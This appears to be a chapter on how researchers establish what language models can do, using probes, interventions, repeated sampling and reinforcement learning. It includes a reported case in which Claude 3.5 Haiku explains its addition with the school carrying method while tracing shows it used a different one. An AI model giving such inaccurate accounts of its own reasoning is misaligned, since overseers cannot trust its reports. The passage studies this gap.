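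Researchers use causal interventions to test whether the model uses the information a probe detects. They alter the vector partway through the computation so that the probe gives a different reading, let the model finish, and check whether the output changes to match the new reading. They have to predict a specific change, because scrambling the vector would also change the output.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

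*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) used both methods on Othello-GPT, a small model trained on the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on colours that keep changing. Othello-GPT was trained only on lists of moves, each written as the name of a square. The lists did not include the board, the colours of the discs, the rules or which squares are next to each other, such as B4 and C4.

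One version of the model was trained on about 112,000 tournament games and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. On new games, the top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time for the tournament version, 0.01% for the random-games version and 93.29% for an untrained copy. Li and colleagues also trained a version on data that left out every game opening with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate was only 0.02%, so memorizing whole games can't explain its accuracy.

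They then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. On the random-games version, linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, while probes with an extra layer were wrong only 1.7% of the time at best, or about one square per board. On the untrained copy, both kinds of probe were wrong about 26% of the time, compared with 47% for always answering "empty". An untrained network can't be using a board to choose legal moves, so the probes' correct readings there came from traces of the input. But the extra layer hardly improved accuracy on the untrained copy, which suggests that the probe itself was not computing the board.

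The researchers altered the model's activity until the probe read a different colour for one square. If the model uses this internal board to predict moves, its predictions should match the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions differed from those moves by an average of 2.68 squares without the edit and 0.12 with it. The edit also worked on boards that no legal game could produce, where the average error fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Because the edit changed the colour of only one square, the model must have computed how that change affected the legal moves.

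The linear probes had done poorly because of how the researchers labelled the squares. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or the opponent ("yours"). A linear probe then got 99.6% of squares right, compared with 75% when the labels were black and white. A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's turn, and no weighted sum of whose disc it is and whose turn it is can express that rule. A probe, like a prompt, may therefore fail only because the experimenters posed the question in the wrong form.

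The new labels also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc's owner by adding a multiple of one fixed vector to the model's activity in each layer. This reduced the average error from 2.72 to 0.10.

However, the board is only part of the mechanism. From about halfway through the game, the model often had the right set of legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probe could read the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it also uses shortcuts late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves. Editing the board still changed its endgame predictions correctly, with an average error of 0.11, so it probably uses both the board and shortcuts at that stage.

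A model can also represent the board internally without using that representation. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes later experiments with Othello models of different depths. The deeper models used their internal boards to choose moves, but interventions on the shallow models did not show that their boards affected which moves they chose.

### Taxi routes without a coherent map

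In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Each ride listed a start, a destination and a series of compass directions. They trained one model on the shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest under simulated traffic, and a third on random routes. Nearly every turn the models predicted was legal, and a probe could identify the current intersection more than 90% of the time. The first model found the shortest route 97% of the time between pairs of places it had not been trained on.

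Making legal next moves is weak evidence that a model has an internal map of the game. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high. A program that ignores the game and picks columns at random will almost always make a legal move, because the columns are rarely full. Two positions may also differ only in which moves are legal many turns later, and a test of the next move would miss that difference.

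They therefore compared longer continuations. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, a model with a coherent map should accept the same continuations after both. If two routes lead to different places, it should accept continuations that are legal from one and not from the other. They counted a continuation as accepted if the model gave every turn in it a probability above 1%. They also imposed detours, replacing some of the model's turns with random legal ones, and checked whether it still completed a valid route. Here are their results for the taxi models and for both versions of Othello-GPT, where a detour is a random legal move:

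| Training data | Same continuations from the same position | Distinguishing continuations recognised | Valid routes or games with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest taxi routes | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| Shortest routes with simulated traffic | 5% | 24% | 3% |
| Random taxi routes | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Othello tournament games | 0% | 27% | 5% |
| Random Othello games | 98% | 100% | 97% |

The first test is strict because the researchers sampled 30 continuations for each pair of routes and counted a single disagreement as failure. If a model's verdicts agreed on 99.9% of individual turns and each continuation had 50 turns, the model would have 1,500 chances to fail and would pass only 22% of the time. The result also depends on the threshold. When the researchers lowered it from 1% to one in a million, the random-routes model's score rose from about half to 99%, but the model then recognised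 only 11% of the distinguishing continuations.

Even a perfect predictor could fail this test. With simulated traffic, the route so far hints at which streets are slow, so two routes to the same corner can justify different predictions. The moves so far in a tournament game also hint at how well the players will play the rest, as in the chess experiments with absurd histories.

Neither point explains away the detour results. The shortest-routes model's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69% when detours were added on 1% of turns. The researchers also drew the street map implied by the random-routes model's directions, and it contained impossible streets and flyovers. When they added errors to correct directions at the model's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so occasional errors can't account for all the incoherence.

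These findings are consistent with the work on Othello-GPT. Nanda and colleagues studied the version trained on random games, which also gave Li and colleagues their clearest results, and that version passes the new tests. The version trained on tournament games fails them, but the original probes were already much less accurate on it, getting about six of the 64 squares wrong. Training on random moves probably helps because the model sees what follows every kind of move, while a model trained on shortest routes never sees how to recover from a wrong turn.

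### Orbits without Newton's law

In a later study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether models rely on the structure behind their data when they learn something new. For Othello, they assigned each board position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned a model on a small number of labelled games. If the model generalises from the board, it should predict the same label for any two games that reach the same position. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on Othello moves scored 0.70, and the same type of network without that training scored 0.71.

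This result need not conflict with that of Li and colleagues, who tested whether the model uses a board to predict moves. The new test measures what the model relies on when it learns another task from a few examples. A model could compute the board in its middle layers and still base its new predictions on something else, such as the set of legal moves. Vafa and colleagues found evidence of this when they fine-tuned a model to output the board itself. The boards it got wrong often had exactly the same legal moves as the real ones.

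Their best-known experiment used planets. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. Then they fine-tuned it to output the gravitational force between a planet and its sun, which Newton's law gives as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The model predicted forces poorly. The researchers used a program to search for a formula that fit its predictions, and the program found a different nonsensical law for each of five samples of solar systems. In one of these laws, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)).

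Predicting an orbit doesn't require knowing the force, though. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) finds that a transformer learns something like Kepler's ellipses when it receives many past positions and something like Newton's forces when it receives few. The model in the 2025 study may therefore have learned a correct description of orbits other than the one its testers were looking for.

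The force test also required the planet's mass, which is hard to infer from the positions. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but the mass has almost no effect on the planet's orbit. In principle the model could infer the mass from how much the planet moves its sun. But Jupiter moves our sun by only about 0.005 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the sun), and the model received positions in steps of 0.014 units. The difficulty of inferring mass may explain some of the errors in the size of the force, but not why three of the five formulas left out distance. The results suggest that the model could predict orbits but, at least after this fine-tuning, could not calculate forces.

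### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Addition is one of the few skills whose mechanism researchers have traced in a commercial language model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small chat model that Anthropic released in October 2024. A single neuron in such a model often responds to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a second network to imitate the neurons' combined effect using 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at once. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as Texas or a number ending in 6. The researchers traced which features influenced which others for a given prompt, then tested the result by suppressing or replacing features in the original model.

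"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes two parallel paths that Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59. One path estimated the size of the answer. The other used only the final digits, and included a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which led to an answer ending in 5. If the first path narrows the total to between 88 and 97, the only number in that range ending in 5 is 95. Neither path carries a 1, because the estimate already accounts for the whole sum.

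If the estimate is too low, the model will answer 85, as if it had added each column and forgotten to carry. The GPT-3 answers that seem to be missing a carry could therefore have come from a method that doesn't involve carrying.

The final-digit feature also appeared in texts that were not arithmetic problems. In one table of astronomical measurements, an observation began at minute 6 and the previous ones had lasted about 39 minutes, so the model predicted that this one would end at minute 45. In another text, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which is 1995 (1959, the year before the first volume, plus 36). When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998. A model that can add will predict such texts better, even though they weren't written to teach addition.

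When asked how it had got 95, Claude replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, but the researchers had traced a different one. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learned to describe addition from people's descriptions of it, whereas its own way of adding developed during training without any description to follow. The reply correctly explains why the answer is 95 but is poor evidence of how the model found it. If the model writes out the steps before answering, it may well follow them.

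The tracing method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and they published the successes. The imitation network also misses some of the model's activity and doesn't explain how the model selects which earlier tokens to use. The experiment with *Polymer* is stronger evidence than the traced paths alone, because the researchers made the replacement in Claude itself and saw the predicted change in its output.

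### When rules of thumb add up to addition

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues studied how several open models, including GPT-J, do arithmetic. They swapped internal activity between different sums to find the parts that affected the answer, then examined individual neurons in those parts. Each important neuron acted as a simple rule of thumb, or heuristic, that responded to a pattern in the numbers and raised the scores of answers that fitted it. For example, one responded when the result was close to 5 and raised the scores of the tokens "5", "05" and "005". The researchers called this mechanism a "bag of heuristics" and concluded that the models had neither memorised the sums nor learned a general procedure.

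Weak rules can combine into a nearly correct method. For example, two numbers below 100 can have any of 199 totals, from 0 to 198. Suppose one rule adds 5 points to the score of every total in the nineties, and another adds 5 points to every total ending in 5. Under the formula for turning scores into probabilities, the first rule alone would give 95 a probability of 9%, and the second alone 5%. Together they would give it 84%, because 95 is the only total that gets points from both. A third rule that favoured odd totals in the upper half of the nineties would raise the probability further.

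Whether such a model can add depends partly on what counts as addition. One answer is that it can, as long as its heuristics cover the whole range. Its answers change when the numbers change and stay the same when only the wording does, as the conditional analysis requires. A few hundred rules that cover a million pairs of numbers are also very different from Block's lookup table, which stores every reply in advance. People use rules of thumb too. The written method taught in schools depends on a memorised table of single-digit sums, and someone who adds 59 by adding 60 and subtracting 1 can certainly add.

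The other answer is that being able to add means having a method that works for numbers of any length, and a collection of rules for three-digit numbers doesn't contain one. The school method works for twenty-digit numbers without any new rules, but a heuristic for totals in the nineties is useless there. GPT-3's accuracy falls steeply on longer sums, as we would expect if its mechanism worked only for a certain range of numbers. On this view, the heuristics imitate addition where training has supplied enough of them, and a correct answer to 36 + 59 doesn't show where they will fail.

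A set of heuristics is enough to support the claim "this model can add numbers below 1,000", provided that the set has no gaps. The mechanism matters more for the broader claim "this model can add", which covers sums that nobody has tested. Evidence that a model processes digits in order and carries would justify more confidence about longer sums than any number of correct answers to short ones.

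Vafa and colleagues cite a 2024 study that also found heuristics in a model trained on Othello. This is compatible with the editing experiments on Othello-GPT, since a model could update its internal board with many small rules instead of one general method and still use that board to choose moves.

### Facts that a model encodes but doesn't state

Probes can also find knowledge that a model's answers don't show. In *Inside-Out* (2025), Zorik Gekhman and colleagues define how well a model knows the answer to a question as the share of pairs, each made up of one correct and one incorrect answer, in which it ranks the correct one higher:

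K = pairs ranked correctly / all pairs

If a question has two correct answers in different wordings and five incorrect ones, there are ten pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. A model that ranks seven of them correctly gets K = 0.7.

Researchers ranked the same answers in two ways. The external ranking used only the model's output probabilities, such as how likely it is to give an answer or to reply that the answer is true. The internal ranking used a linear probe trained on other questions to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Across three open models, the internal ranking's score, K, was 40% higher on average, which would be, for example, 0.7 instead of 0.5.

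In some cases the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one, although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who looked only at the model's answers would have concluded that it did not know the fact.

Recognising an answer is usually easier than producing one, but that can't explain the 40% gap, because both rankings measure recognition. The probe can't have learned the facts from its training either, because that training used different questions. It might have learned general signs of a correct answer, such as how specific the answer is, in which case the gap would partly reflect the probe's training. Unlike the edits to Othello-GPT's board, the ranking doesn't show that the model ever uses this information. It is therefore safer to say that the model encodes the fact than that the model can state it.

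### Skills that appear before prompts reveal them

The order in which skills appear during training is another kind of evidence. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024), by Core Francisco Park and colleagues, tracked small diffusion models during training. These models generate images, and they learn to remove noise instead of predicting the next token. In the simplest experiment, the training pictures showed large red, large blue and small red circles, and the test was to produce a small blue one. To do this, a model had to combine a size and a colour that had never appeared together in its training.

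At several points in training, Park and colleagues asked the model for a small blue circle. They also tried strengthening the part of its internal activity that encoded colour or size. This produced small blue circles well before an ordinary request did. Exaggerating the colour in the input also worked early. Park and colleagues describe this as a gap between competence and performance, since the model had learned to combine the two properties but could not yet do so in response to an ordinary request.

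An intervention can supply a skill as well as reveal it, just as a prompt can contain the answer. If the researchers had copied in activity from a model that was already drawing a small blue circle, success would have shown very little about whether this model had the skill. Here they only strengthened a property that the model had learned from other pictures, and it produced the combination. Exaggerated inputs also worked without any access to the model's internals, which supports the view that the model already had the skill.

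These were toy models, although the researchers also studied training on photographs of faces. The researchers hypothesize that large models may have hidden skills of this kind too. If so, some skills that seem to appear suddenly in tests may have been present for a while. An evaluator who tests a model during training with one standard prompt would date the skill to when that prompt started to work, which could be later than when the model learned it.

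### How far the methods reach

Researchers know the true state of an Othello board, so they can check a probe's readings against it. They can also predict which moves should be legal if the board is changed. For a skill such as finding software flaws, nobody has a comparable list of the states a model should track. Today's leading models are also vastly larger than Othello-GPT.

The groups that developed many of these methods have lowered their ambitions. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. Anthropic's team followed a year later. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says the team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks completely by breaking them down into interpretable parts. The team now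 prioritizes work that could improve safety immediately or within about 18 months, partly because the full account has proved hard to obtain.

Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. When a model solves a problem that way, an evaluator has no written steps to show whether it used a general method or a shortcut, so internal evidence becomes more important for judging its capabilities.

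The tools that Anthropic's team now finds most promising translate internal activity into ordinary text. For one of them, the natural language autoencoder, Anthropic trained Claude itself to produce the translation. Anthropic already uses such tools to help monitor its deployed models, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. As evidence of a capability, a translation has the same weakness as a probe, because it may describe information that the model never uses. Since a language model writes it, it may also be a plausible but false story, like Claude's account of carrying the 1. Researchers can test a translation as they tested Othello-GPT's board, by changing the activity it describes and checking whether the model's output changes to match.

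## What further training and repeated sampling show

When a model fails with every prompt an evaluator tries, the evaluator can train it a little more, or sample hundreds of answers to the same question and check whether any is right. The model often succeeds with either method. But extra training can teach a skill as well as reveal one, and a model without the skill will sometimes guess correctly if it gets enough attempts.

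### Able or quick to learn

Harding and Sharadin treat a fine-tuned model's success as only indirect evidence about the original model. If a model needs very little fine-tuning to do something, compared with the computation used to train it originally, they take this as evidence that it already had the ability. They add that the amount of fine-tuning needed might measure how hard the ability is to elicit.

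The inference is strong when the training is too slight to have taught the skill, as with the two solved sums that got GPT-J to add. But a short course can also teach something new to a learner with the right background. Someone who reads Spanish but not Portuguese may learn to read Portuguese in only a few weeks. Likewise, a model that adds each column correctly but never carries might learn to carry from a little fine-tuning. Before that, it would get 27 + 35 wrong however the question was worded, so it lacked the skill even though it was close to having it.

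The content of the extra training can help show whether the model already had the skill or learned it from that training. Suppose an evaluator fine-tunes the model only on sums that need no carrying, and it then gets 27 + 35 right as well. The examples can't have taught it to carry, so it probably already knew how. If the examples had included carrying, the model might have learned it from them. The evaluator could also give the same training to a copy of the model saved much earlier in its original training. If that copy clearly lacks the skill at first but learns it just as fast, fast learning is weak evidence that the final model already had it.

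The distinction between having a skill and being able to learn it quickly matters more to people who can only prompt the model, because they can't use a skill it hasn't learned. Someone who has the weights can train the model, so a skill that takes an hour to teach is nearly as useful to them as one it already has.

### Pass@k and lucky guesses

Repeated sampling leaves the weights alone, so its results are about the original model. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then

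pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Nobody knows p exactly, and drawing just k answers gives a noisy result. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, use the standard remedy, which comes from research on code-writing models. They draw a larger number of answers, n, count the correct ones, c, and calculate

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

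C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct answer. If 2 of 10 answers are correct and k is 3, 56 of the 120 possible choices contain only wrong answers, so the estimate is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. Putting p = 0.2 into the first formula would give 49%, and on average this shortcut underestimates the true value. A model's score on a test is the average of the estimates for the test's problems.

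A high pass@k at large k does not necessarily show skill. A guesser who is right on average once in 1,000 tries has a pass@1,000 of about 63%. Like UNIFORM, the program that picks tokens at random, the guesser sometimes succeeds but does not do so reliably.

This is a practical problem for the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition that researchers often use to test models. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Yue and colleagues sampled 1,024 answers to each of the 30 problems from the 2024 competition. With that many tries, a program that picked numbers at random would solve about 19 of them. They list 23 problems as solvable by the base model Qwen2.5-7B and 19 as solvable by a version with further training. Models don't guess uniformly, but these totals alone are poor evidence that either model can do competition mathematics.

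The researchers therefore added controls. They read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On the school problems of GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid derivation for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained version for 23 of 25. On the AIME, the base model had one for 5 of 6, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained version for 4 of 6. The researchers also removed the AIME problems that the base model occasionally got right without any working, and the comparison between the models was much the same on the remaining 18. They also tested programming, where a lucky guess is almost impossible because an answer has to pass a set of tests.

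In effect, pass@k measures a model combined with a perfect checker. A valid solution that appears once in 1,000 attempts is useful only if something can pick it out. A programmer with good tests can run all 1,000 candidates and keep the one that works, so the model and the tests together solve the problem reliably. A student with no answer key gains little from one correct answer among 999 wrong ones.

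Developers now use the measure to evaluate base models more reliably. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) explains that these models often make formatting errors and that their results vary a lot between samples, so a single attempt at a hard problem is not very informative.

### Reinforcement learning and the base model's limits

Yue and colleagues wanted to know what reinforcement learning adds to a model when a program can check its answers. DeepSeek-R1 and other "reasoning" models owe much of their skill to this kind of training. The model writes several answers to a problem, and the program gives each a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. In a widely used version called GRPO, each answer then gets an advantage:

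advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight answers are right, the right ones get an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem, a failure that *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to fix. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries will get at least one of eight answers right only 0.8% of the time. We should therefore expect this training to strengthen behavior the model already shows occasionally more readily than it creates new behavior.

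The results fit that expectation. In one experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on those and on 821 others. These are the percentages solved in one attempt and in 256:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
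| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The trained model does far better than the base model with one attempt and slightly worse with 256. Yue and colleagues found similar crossovers with other models, in programming and in problems that include pictures. The base model solved 23 of the AIME problems, including all 19 that the trained model solved. It also gave high probabilities to the trained model's solutions, although the researchers checked this on only two problems. They concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce, and adds no new kinds of reasoning.

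By contrast, a model fine-tuned on solutions written by a stronger model (distillation) stayed well above the base model at every k. Extra training can thus extend what a model solves, at least when the training examples contain something it lacked.

### New successes behind a falling total

A model can learn to solve new problems and still solve fewer in total, if it loses more than it gains. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed problems that a base model had failed in all of 256 attempts. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve an appreciable share of them, including some from a test that was not part of the training, but it no longer solved some problems that the base model had solved.

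Failing 256 times doesn't prove that a model's chance of success is zero. A model with a 0.2% chance per attempt would fail all 256 about 60% of the time, and would then have a 40% chance of solving the problem in another 256 attempts without any training. A fair comparison must therefore give the base model the second 256 attempts too. Another result avoids this difficulty. When the researchers let the model learn only from problems it had failed in all eight attempts, its overall pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests.

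Wen, Liu and Zheng (2026) object to scoring answers alone. They give credit only when the reasoning is also correct, and argue that reinforcement learning promotes correct reasoning and reduces lucky guesses. If so, ordinary pass@k favors the base model, which guesses more. The objection is serious for the AIME. It is less convincing for GSM8K, where nearly all the hard problems that the base model solved had a valid derivation, and it can't explain the crossovers in programming.

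Another reply is that the training in these experiments was too short. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues argued that prolonged reinforcement learning extends what a model can solve and keeps it ahead of its base model. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, retested their model and several others and found faults in the evidence on both sides.

One fault is that estimates of pass@k for neighbouring values of k reuse the same answers, so two curves can cross by chance and stay crossed over a long range. Only one of nine publicly available trained models showed a crossover that passed Yang's test, and that crossover no longer passed after a correction for multiple testing.

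Another fault is the limit on answer length, because an answer that hits the limit counts as wrong and base models tend to write longer, less disciplined solutions. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, 30.6% of one base model's answers were cut short, compared with 12.2% for its trained version, and the curves did not cross. The curves did cross on the same 1,000 problems when the limit was about 32,000 tokens.

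Yang then used the longer limit on 1,060 competition problems, after removing any that appeared in one of the training sets. The table shows the trained model's lead over its base in percentage points:

| Trained model | Weights | Lead with 1 attempt | Lead with 128 attempts | Reliable crossover? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 1.5 billion | 7.6 | −2.0 | yes |
| ProRL | 1.5 billion | 11.4 | −2.1 | yes |
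| AceReason | 7 billion | 5.3 | 0.8 | no |
| Skywork-OR1 | 7 billion | 3.7 | −0.1 | no |

The ProRL model falls behind on these problems despite its long training, but falling behind is not inevitable. The "base" models in this table are not strictly base models, because they had already learned from solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. Yang also ran reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which is closer to a true base model. All four versions trained this way fell behind it at about 200 attempts and were still behind at 4,096. A version with ordinary fine-tuning on examples stayed ahead throughout.

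The base model's lead at large k comes from problems that training made harder for the model. The ProRL model's base solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After reinforcement learning, the model solved one of them 105 times and the other never. On average, training improved performance on hard problems, but on 2% to 3% of the problems that the base could solve, the trained model settled on a single wrong answer. It usually kept to that answer even when Yang gave it the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution. A falling pass@256 therefore shows that some problems became harder for the model, but it doesn't show what the model learned about the others.

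Theoretical work is consistent with this. According to a theorem in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), the base model must eventually overtake the trained one as more samples are drawn if training lowers success on enough of the problems the base model rarely solves, but need not otherwise. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) stays closer to the original conclusion, holding that without an outside source of new solutions, reinforcement learning mainly changes how often a model produces the solutions it already samples.

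*Ring-Zero* (2026) reports the largest of these experiments, which started from a base model with a trillion weights. Pass@1,024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. After the first stage of reinforcement learning, the model solved 84.2% of the 2026 AIME problems in a single attempt. The researchers describe a phase of discovery followed by a phase of sharpening, but they also call the knowledge from the original training a rigid upper bound and describe the early discoveries as dormant abilities.

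Pass@1,024 would rise whether training brought out a dormant ability or created a new one, so the curve can't show which happened. Part of the rise may have nothing to do with mathematics, because the same training also rewarded a fixed answer format and gradually allowed longer answers.

### Rewards that carry no information

Rewarding a model for right answers gives it at least a little information about mathematics. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, removed that information by assigning rewards at random. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, still rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded.

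Random rewards can't teach mathematics, so the improvement must have come from something already in the model. Shao and colleagues attribute it to the way GRPO limits the size of each update, which they argue favours behaviour that is already common, even when the rewards are random. In this model, one such behaviour was reasoning by writing a program without running it, which rose from 65% to over 90% of answers. Llama 3 and OLMo 2, two other families of models, often gained nothing from random rewards.

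The starting score was also lower than it had to be. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the same group, reports that a "spurious" prompt improved the model's MATH-500 result by 19.4% over the default prompt without any training. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) warns that leaving out the usual instruction to put the final answer in a box can change the baseline substantially. A better prompt might therefore have raised the score as much as training did.

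The random rewards may have brought out memorized answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, cites a test in which models received the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and had to complete it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text for 54.6% of the problems, and Llama 3.1 8B for only 3.8%. On a test with problems the models had not seen in training, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards shift the model towards retrieving stored answers. The review leaves the question open, partly because other researchers found gains in models outside the Qwen family. Either way, the model used something already in its weights, which could be stored answers as well as skills.

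*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random rewards to test what a model has learned so far. The researchers applied reinforcement learning, with either correct or random rewards, to copies of a model saved at different points in its original training. The earliest copies barely improved with either. Later copies improved with correct rewards but only weakly with random ones. With copies saved later still, some runs reached high accuracy even with random rewards.

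Copies from the middle stage learn the skill quickly but cannot yet perform it. The researchers suggest that these copies have the relevant knowledge but have not combined it into a form they can readily use. An evaluator who relied only on fast learning from correct rewards would credit them with the skill too early. Failure with random rewards is weaker evidence than success, though, because only some runs succeeded even at the last stage.

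### Better sampling without training

If reinforcement learning only makes a model's likelier solutions more frequent, sampling differently should have much the same effect. Karan and Du (2025) tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling* by raising the probability of each whole answer to the fourth power, so that an answer twice as probable as another became 16 times as probable.

Lowering the temperature also favours probable text, but does so one token at a time. Suppose one opening has a probability of 40% and leads to a single solution, while another has a probability of 60% and leads to three solutions of 20% each. Raising the openings' probabilities to the fourth power gives the second opening 84% of the samples. Raising the complete solutions' probabilities to the fourth power instead gives the first opening 84%, because it leads to the most probable solution.

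No program can list every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate the result. Their program writes part of an answer, picks a random point in it, rewrites everything after that point and compares the two versions. It tends to keep the version that the model gives a higher probability, and it repeats these steps as the answer grows. The program never checks whether an answer is correct.

They compared this with reinforcement learning on mathematics, using MATH-500 and HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. These are the percentages solved with one final answer:

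| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 49.8 | 32.9 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 62.8 | 52.4 |
| Whole-answer method | 74.8 | 57.3 | 70.6 | 62.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.5 | 53.7 | 74.0 | 56.1 |

On MATH-500, sampling Qwen2.5-Math-7B at low temperature alone achieves two-thirds of the gain from reinforcement learning, and the whole-answer method achieves 87%. The whole-answer method does better than the reinforcement-trained models on programming, which they were not further trained on. Given many attempts per problem, it also does about as well as the base model, whereas reinforcement learning can leave a model unable to solve problems it could solve before. The method generates about nine times as many tokens per answer.

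Contamination limits what the MATH-500 figures show, since a memorised solution is also a highly probable one. But the method adds no information about the right answers, so whatever produced them was already in the weights. Harding and Sharadin would count a model with very elaborate machinery around it as a new model. If rewriting an answer ten times per block of text still counts as sampling, though, the base model can solve many problems that it fails under ordinary sampling. Later work has refined the approach, and *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) compares its version with several others that also need no training.

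### When sharpening amounts to a new skill

As of late 2026, the evidence suggests that reinforcement learning mostly makes language models reliable at things they could already do sometimes. It also lets them solve some problems that the base model had failed hundreds of times, though they lose the ability to solve some others. None of these experiments shows reinforcement learning creating a skill whose components were missing from the base model. It can build a skill from scratch in other settings, as when AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go, but Yue and colleagues point out that a language model has vastly more possible outputs to explore and that its original training steers it towards familiar ones.

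But making familiar steps more reliable can have large effects. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and a base model gets each one right 70% of the time, independently of the others. It will complete the solution about once in 1,250 attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 98%, the model will succeed 67% of the time. With 100 steps, the base model's chance is about 3 in 10¹⁶, so no feasible amount of sampling would produce a solution, while the trained model would succeed 13% of the time.

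Drawing more answers from the base model could not have produced a solution to the 100-step problem, even though the model could do each step and training could be said to have only sharpened abilities it already had. If no better way of sampling makes the steps reliable either, then the base model was well placed to learn to solve the whole problem but could not yet do so.

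## What forecasts and surprises show about designers' knowledge

A developer who tested the base model on the 100-step problem would have seen only failures. After further training, the model would have succeeded about once in eight tries. The skill would have seemed to appear suddenly, although the model's accuracy on each step had only risen from 70% to 98%. People often take surprises like this as evidence that developers don't know what they are building. Whether that follows depends on what developers can predict and why they were surprised.

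### Predictable loss, unpredictable skills

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reports that when developers increase a language model's computation, data and number of weights together, its loss falls so regularly that they can predict a large model's loss from those of smaller ones. Particular skills often don't follow such a regular curve. On three-digit addition, every version of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion weights scored below 1%, the second-largest version scored 8%, and the largest scored 80%. DeepMind's language model Gopher showed a similar jump on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams on which guessing scores 25%. Versions with fewer than 6 billion weights scored below 30%, and the full model, with 280 billion, scored 60%.

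The skill's growth looks abrupt partly because the data has gaps. GPT-3 had no version between 13 and 175 billion weights, so nobody knows how steadily the skill would have grown across that range.

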